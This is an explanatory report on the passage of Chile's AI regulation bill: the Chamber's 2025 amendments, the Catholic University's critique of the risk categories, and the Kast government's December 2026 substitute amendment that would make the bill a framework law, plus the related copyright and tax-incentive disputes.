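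Valle's ministry took the bill through its second round in committee, which considered more than 100 amendments and finished on 6 October. The government withdrew the article on the new post to save money and keep the debate on the substance. It also proposed clearer wording, more support for innovation and more public information about AI. In CADE Project's *Chile's Artificial Intelligence Regulation Bill Advances to the Senate*, Valle argues that the bill is about the rules for using AI, not whether Chile should use it, and promises "protected rights, enabled innovation, and public trust".

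The Chamber passed the bill on 13 October 2025 but rejected several provisions that deputies had asked to vote on separately. The bill then went to the Senate. Corvalán (2026) reported in *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno en la ley* that Kast's government has since prepared a substitute amendment there to make the bill more flexible.

### What the Chamber changed

The separate votes mainly affected the institutions. They removed the advisory council, which was to propose the list of high-risk systems. CADE Project reports that a dedicated enforcement authority did not pass either. *Ley de inteligencia artificial* (Amunátegui, Aránguiz and Jara, 2025), a critique from the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, lists offences and penalties in the text that reached the Senate. If CADE means the data protection agency's role as supervisor, the bill now provides for penalties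 without saying who will impose them. Boric's ministry based its advice to its successors on the committee's version, not the one the Chamber sent to the Senate, and still recommended setting up the council.

The definitions also changed, judging by the articles that Amunátegui and colleagues quote. The categories now refer to "uses" rather than "systems". High risk now means a significant risk to fundamental rights, and the definition no longer mentions health, safety, the environment or consumers separately. This may make little difference, because the Constitution protects several of the same interests. An incident must now have caused harm, whereas the 2024 text also included cases that could have caused it. Breaches of copyright now count as incidents too.

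Deputies also added a rule that providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must label the results as artificial or disclose that they have altered them. They gave a larger role to the Council for Transparency, which oversees access to public information, and added provisions on AI literacy and the state's part in building AI infrastructure.

### The Catholic University's critique

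Carlos Amunátegui and Matías Aránguiz, who teach law, and the mathematician Alejandro Jara published their critique in December 2025, two months after the Chamber's vote. They accept that AI can violate people's rights, but they think a single law with risk categories is the wrong way to prevent that.

They begin with Article 1, on the law's purpose. In their view, it tries to regulate a general-purpose technology as if it were one industry, which they compare to passing a framework law on electricity or mathematics. A chatbot that handles customer complaints raises questions of consumer law, while one that assists surgeons raises questions of medical liability. This is a good reason to regulate uses, but the bill already does that, at least in principle. The Chamber weakened the distinction between regulating uses and regulating the technology itself by defining "use" so broadly that it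 includes development and testing. Their criticism of the article's second paragraph is stronger, because that paragraph commits the state to promoting AI and its infrastructure, but no later article explains how.

The problems they raise with Article 3 are easier to fix. The definition of an AI system puts very different technologies under the same rules, several definitions of biometrics overlap, and "emotion recognition system" is defined but never used again. This last mistake was already in the 2024 text, which banned inferring emotions in some settings without using the term.

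The paper also describes the bill's general principles, such as fairness and accountability, as too vague to settle a dispute. The 2024 text supports this view because it required every operator to follow the principles but did not list breaking them as an offence. The ministry and the data protection agency were supposed to turn the principles into practical guidance.

The main disagreement is over Article 6, which contains the risk categories. The authors argue that nobody can predict everything a general-purpose model will do, and that companies would have to work through compliance rules before they could enter the market. The ministry replied that the bill does not require prior authorisation and that checks on high-risk systems come afterwards. That is true, and it answers the charge that officials would delay new products. Companies would still bear the cost of preparing, because they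 cannot add records, documentation and human supervision once an inspection begins. General-purpose models are also a difficulty for the bill. The EU wrote separate rules for them, but the Chilean government's text had none.

The critique is most convincing on enforcement. Experts whom the Library of Congress consulted in 2024 feared that companies that could not afford to comply would not declare their systems. This is a serious weakness in a law that relies on companies to classify themselves. R. Durán pointed out in a 2024 submission for CENIA, the ministry's own technical partner, that the data protection agency would receive broad new powers without a clear increase in its budget. The finance committee had similar doubts about the cost.

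Amunátegui and colleagues propose removing the risk categories and the offences and fines that depend on them. Regulators in each sector would instead adapt existing laws, starting with consumer protection, vehicles and medical devices. Developers would follow common technical standards when building and training models, and courts would decide on compensation. Under a "safe harbour", courts would presume that a company certified to a recognised international standard had taken proper care.

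This would give companies more certainty, but the rejected job applicant would be in a weaker position than under the 2024 text. The applicant would have to prove fault and causation against a company that the court presumed to be careful, and no agency would investigate first. One reason to have a public supervisor is that, as the paper itself notes, digital harms are often spread over many people, the individual losses are too small to matter in court, and usually nobody has standing to sue.

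Other critics wanted more protection. The Library of Congress's experts recommended more audits, reports to the agency without waiting for a complaint, and third-party access to enforcement data. The Council for Transparency found the provisions on transparency and explanation inadequate. The Catholic University paper is also stricter than the government was on the state's own use of AI. It proposes that, before spending money on any system that helps decide who receives benefits, public bodies register and audit it, and that they give people understandable reasons for the decisions it makes about them.

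## Why is the Kast government replacing the bill, and with what?

On 4 December 2026 Kast's government asked the Senate to replace the whole AI bill. Its substitute amendment would turn the bill into a framework law, which sets out principles and leaves penalties to other laws. The science minister, Ximena Lincolao, who wrote the original draft of the amendment, thinks the existing text, with its four risk levels and fines, would hold back AI development in Chile. The government filed the amendment more than three months after announcing it, and after other parts of the government had objected to her draft.

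### Lincolao's case against the bill

Ex-Ante's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026) reported on 30 August that the government would file the amendment within days. Lincolao called Boric's bill "incongruente" (incongruous) and objected that it followed European law, with its focus on preventing risks and prohibiting uses. She preferred to learn from countries such as the United States and Singapore, which aimed to encourage investment and innovation.

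She is right about the bill's origin. The Senate also describes it as inspired by the EU's AI Act, according to CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley*. "Prohibition" is less accurate, because most of the bill's duties concern high-risk systems, which would stay legal.

Neither Singapore nor the United States, Lincolao's preferred models, has a general AI law like the EU's. Singapore relies mostly on voluntary guidelines, tools for testing AI systems, and existing laws, such as those on personal data. In the United States, federal agencies apply existing laws to AI, and several states have passed AI laws. Both countries also have far more capital and computing power than Chile, so light regulation may not be the reason for their success.

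Lincolao's deeper worry is dependence on other countries' technology. Cooperativa's *Lincolao llama a dejar el miedo en debate de la IA* (2026) reported on 4 October that her amendment would have no risk categories. She wanted to allow development, testing and experimentation at every level, and said that a country that only observes is "un pasajero" (a passenger). Boric's government had the same worry when it backed LatamGPT, but Lincolao also claims that the bill would make the dependence worse. Chile has no direct evidence on this because the bill has never been in force. UNESCO's 2023 assessment pointed to low research spending and too little computing power, neither of which lighter rules alone would fix.

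The same day, Lincolao told Gómez (2026), in *Ximena Lincolao*, that the choice between innovation and safety was a false dilemma. In her view, a flexible framework law is the way to get both. Boric's ministers said much the same about their own bill, which Valle promised would protect rights and enable innovation. The two governments therefore disagree mainly about method, especially about whether companies should have specific duties before a system causes harm. Lincolao's claim also makes her case harder to prove, because if safety and innovation are compatible, she has to show that these particular duties are badly designed or cost too much.

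She also wanted a less fearful debate, because "el miedo paraliza" (fear paralyses). She accepted that AI would increase unemployment and proposed training as the answer, as Couve's ministry had in 2021.

### The experts' warning

The main objection to her plan was public before those interviews. On 5 September, Corvalán reported experts' warnings that the government would have to reduce bureaucracy while still protecting people's rights.

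The bill's duties apply before anything goes wrong, while most other laws offer a remedy afterwards. Suppose a hospital's AI system wrongly gives older patients low priority on a waiting list. If the system counted as high-risk under the 2024 text, the hospital would need records and trained supervisors, who might notice the pattern. Without those duties, a patient could still complain or sue, but might never learn that the system had made a mistake. But the records and supervision cost money even when the system works well, and a small developer may struggle to afford them.

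Lincolao's general answer in October was that safety and innovation do not conflict. The amendment is more specific. It would leave penalties to existing laws and focus the new law on the state.

### Objections inside the government

The few days that the government had promised in August turned into months. It was still preparing its amendment on 22 September, when Lincolao was in Washington with a Chilean delegation that visited NASA and the White House. Corvalán (2026) reported in *Con visitas a la NASA y a la Casa Blanca* that the delegation wanted to learn from other countries' experience with AI standards and governance.

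Cooperativa's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026) reported that by early November the draft had drawn technical, legal and fiscal objections within the government. They came from the Finance Ministry, from Segpres, the ministry that manages the government's legislation, and from the President's advisers, known as the Segundo Piso (second floor) after their offices in the palace.

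The fiscal dispute concerned 100 per cent accelerated depreciation, a tax benefit that would let technology firms deduct the full cost of equipment from their taxable profit at once instead of over several years. Suppose a firm buys servers for 600 million pesos and the tax rules normally spread the cost over six years. At an illustrative tax rate of 25 per cent, deducting 100 million in the first year would save the firm 25 million pesos. Deducting the full cost would save it 150 million that year, provided it had enough profit to use the deduction.

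The firm would pay more tax in later years, when it had nothing left to deduct, so much of the cost to the state would come from collecting tax later. Until then, the Treasury would have less money, and the shortfall would grow if investment increased. The benefit would also favour profitable companies with expensive equipment over start-ups that do not yet make a profit.

Finance minister Jorge Quiroz and his team rejected the benefit, according to Ex-Ante's *Diferencias de Lincolao con Hacienda por la ley de IA* (12 November 2026). This was a setback for Lincolao's programme because the benefit would have given companies a direct financial reason to invest, while looser rules only remove a possible obstacle.

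By then, the delay itself had drawn criticism. In the newspaper column *Ley de IA en Chile*, Gandolfi (2026) warned that Chile risked regulating too late. He thought the argument between politicians, and between people who want to speed AI up and people who want to restrict it, missed the main question of which model of governance would protect people and also help Chile develop its own AI.

### The Senate committee votes without the amendment

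In early November, the Senate's committee on future challenges, science, technology and innovation stopped waiting for the government's text and unanimously gave the existing bill general approval. Rojo Edwards chairs the committee, which includes senators from both the left and the right. Its other members are Daniella Cicardini, Ricardo Celis, Luciano Cruz-Coke and Manuel José Ossandón.

Senators could support general approval whether they preferred Lincolao's version or Boric's, so the vote did not endorse the risk levels. But it put pressure on the government. CNN Chile reported that the committee had provisionally set 4 December as the deadline for amendments and expected the ministry's proposal by then. The government filed it on that day.

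The committee's vote also cleared the bill for debate by the full Senate, but no vote there had been publicly reported by 7 December. Although the amendment has been filed, the Chamber's version remains the text before the Senate until senators vote to replace it.

Cooperativa's *Diputados aprobaron en general proyecto que regula la IA* (2026) concerns a separate bill on deepfakes, which the Chamber approved in general in July.

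### What the amendment would change

Lincolao said the amendment "consagra la libertad para innovar" (enshrines the freedom to innovate), Olmos and Rivera (2026) report in *Ministra Lincolao sobre indicación sustitutiva al proyecto de ley de IA*. They describe a law that lets people develop, use and adopt AI without prior authorisation, focuses strongly on the state, and leaves penalties to sectoral and general laws.

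| | Chamber's version, October 2025 | Substitute amendment, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | Four risk levels, based on the EU's AI Act | Framework law that enables AI, with no risk levels |
| Scope | Providers, implementers, importers and distributors | Development, use and adoption of AI, with a strong focus on the state |
| Prohibitions | Social scoring, harmful manipulation and most real-time biometric identification in public, among others | None based on a risk level |
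| Duties | Stricter for high-risk uses | None based on a risk level; no prior authorisation |
| Supervisor | Unclear after the Chamber's separate votes | Enforcement of penalties by the bodies responsible for other laws |
| Fines | Up to 20,000 UTM | Those in sectoral and general laws |

Removing the duties and fines attached to each risk level is a larger change than promising not to require prior authorisation, because the previous government's 2024 text did not require it either.

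Dropping the risk levels would remove the structure for deciding which systems need closer attention, though a framework law could still ban particular practices. The Senate's summary of the existing bill lists education, employment, health and public order as areas with strict limits and greater obligations. A framework law would leave such detail to the laws for each sector, some of which predate modern AI.

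Senators who keep the Chamber's risk levels would still have to settle who enforces them and against whom. The Senate's summary includes a body that would supervise companies, impose fines and audit high-risk systems, but the Chamber appears to have removed that body, so the summary may reflect the bill's original design. The summary also mentions only foreign companies domiciled in Chile, which is narrower than the 2024 text.

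The practical effect of Lincolao's approach depends on how well other laws cover AI. An applicant rejected by the retailer whose software ranks women lower than men would have some protection without an AI law. The Labour Code already forbids discrimination in hiring, and the data protection law that Congress passed in 2024 gives people rights against significant decisions made purely by automated means. That law's fines for the most serious breaches also reach 20,000 UTM. But the retailer and its supplier would have no AI-specific duty to test the training data for bias, and the applicant might not be able to find out how the software had produced the ranking.

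The amendment resembles a proposal that Amunátegui and colleagues made a year earlier, which would also have replaced the risk categories with laws for each sector. But their plan included updating those laws and auditing some of the state's systems. Without similar updates to the sectoral laws, relying on them for penalties would mostly keep private companies in their current position.

Amunátegui and colleagues also wanted Chilean rules to share some standards with other countries' laws so that the rules would be compatible. Less compatibility is a possible drawback of moving away from the European model. A Chilean company that sells AI systems in the EU must follow the AI Act there whatever Chile decides, and similar rules at home would spare it some duplicate work. A company that sells only in Chile would gain more from the lighter rules.

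If the Senate adopts the amendment, the bill must return to the Chamber of Deputies. Voters elected a new Chamber in November 2025, after the previous one passed the risk-based text, so that vote is a poor guide to how deputies would vote now. The new Chamber has already voted against the government on one part of its AI plans, the use of copyrighted works.

### The copyright exception

Training an AI model usually means copying large numbers of texts, images or recordings. If copyright protects them, the developer may need each owner's permission. The exception that Lincolao's ministry defended in 2026 would have let developers analyse protected works without permission.

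The government put this exception in a different bill, a broad package of economic measures known as the National Reconstruction Plan, the *megarreforma* or the *Ley Miscelánea*. According to *¿Es la IA una amenaza para la autoría artística?* (Espinoza, 2026), Article 8 would have amended the Intellectual Property Law to allow the use of protected works to train models. The Clinic reported that the provision copied, word for word, one from Boric's government that Congress had already rejected, so Lincolao evidently did not object to all of Boric's approach.

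Supporters of such exceptions argue that nobody can negotiate separately with the owners of millions of works, and that developers will train their models in countries that do not require such negotiations. Singapore, one of the countries Lincolao takes as a model, has allowed copying for computational analysis since 2021 if the developer has lawful access to the works. The EU also has an exception, but outside scientific research it lets copyright owners opt out. Critics in Chile objected to letting AI developers use people's work without permission. Authors and artists also have an economic concern, because a model trained on their work may produce material that competes with it.

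On 20 May 2026 the Chamber rejected the exception by 104 votes to 43, with 7 abstentions. The vote concerned only the article, and the bill went on to the Senate.

Quiroz tried again in the Senate. El Mostrador's *La tercera vida de artículo sobre IA* (2026) reported on 8 July that he had promised a "tercera versión" (third version) of the article, but that there were serious doubts in the Senate's finance committee about whether it belonged in the economic package. Four days later, although the bill as a whole had advanced, Espinoza described artistic creation as one of the remaining obstacles to its full approval. Even if the Senate had restored the article, the deputies, who had rejected it by more than two to one, would have had to vote on it again.

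According to Olmos and Rivera, the December amendment leaves tax incentives and the use of protected works for Congress to debate. Legislators can propose a copyright exception, but under the Constitution only the President can propose a tax benefit, so senators cannot add the accelerated depreciation unless Kast's government settles its internal disagreement.
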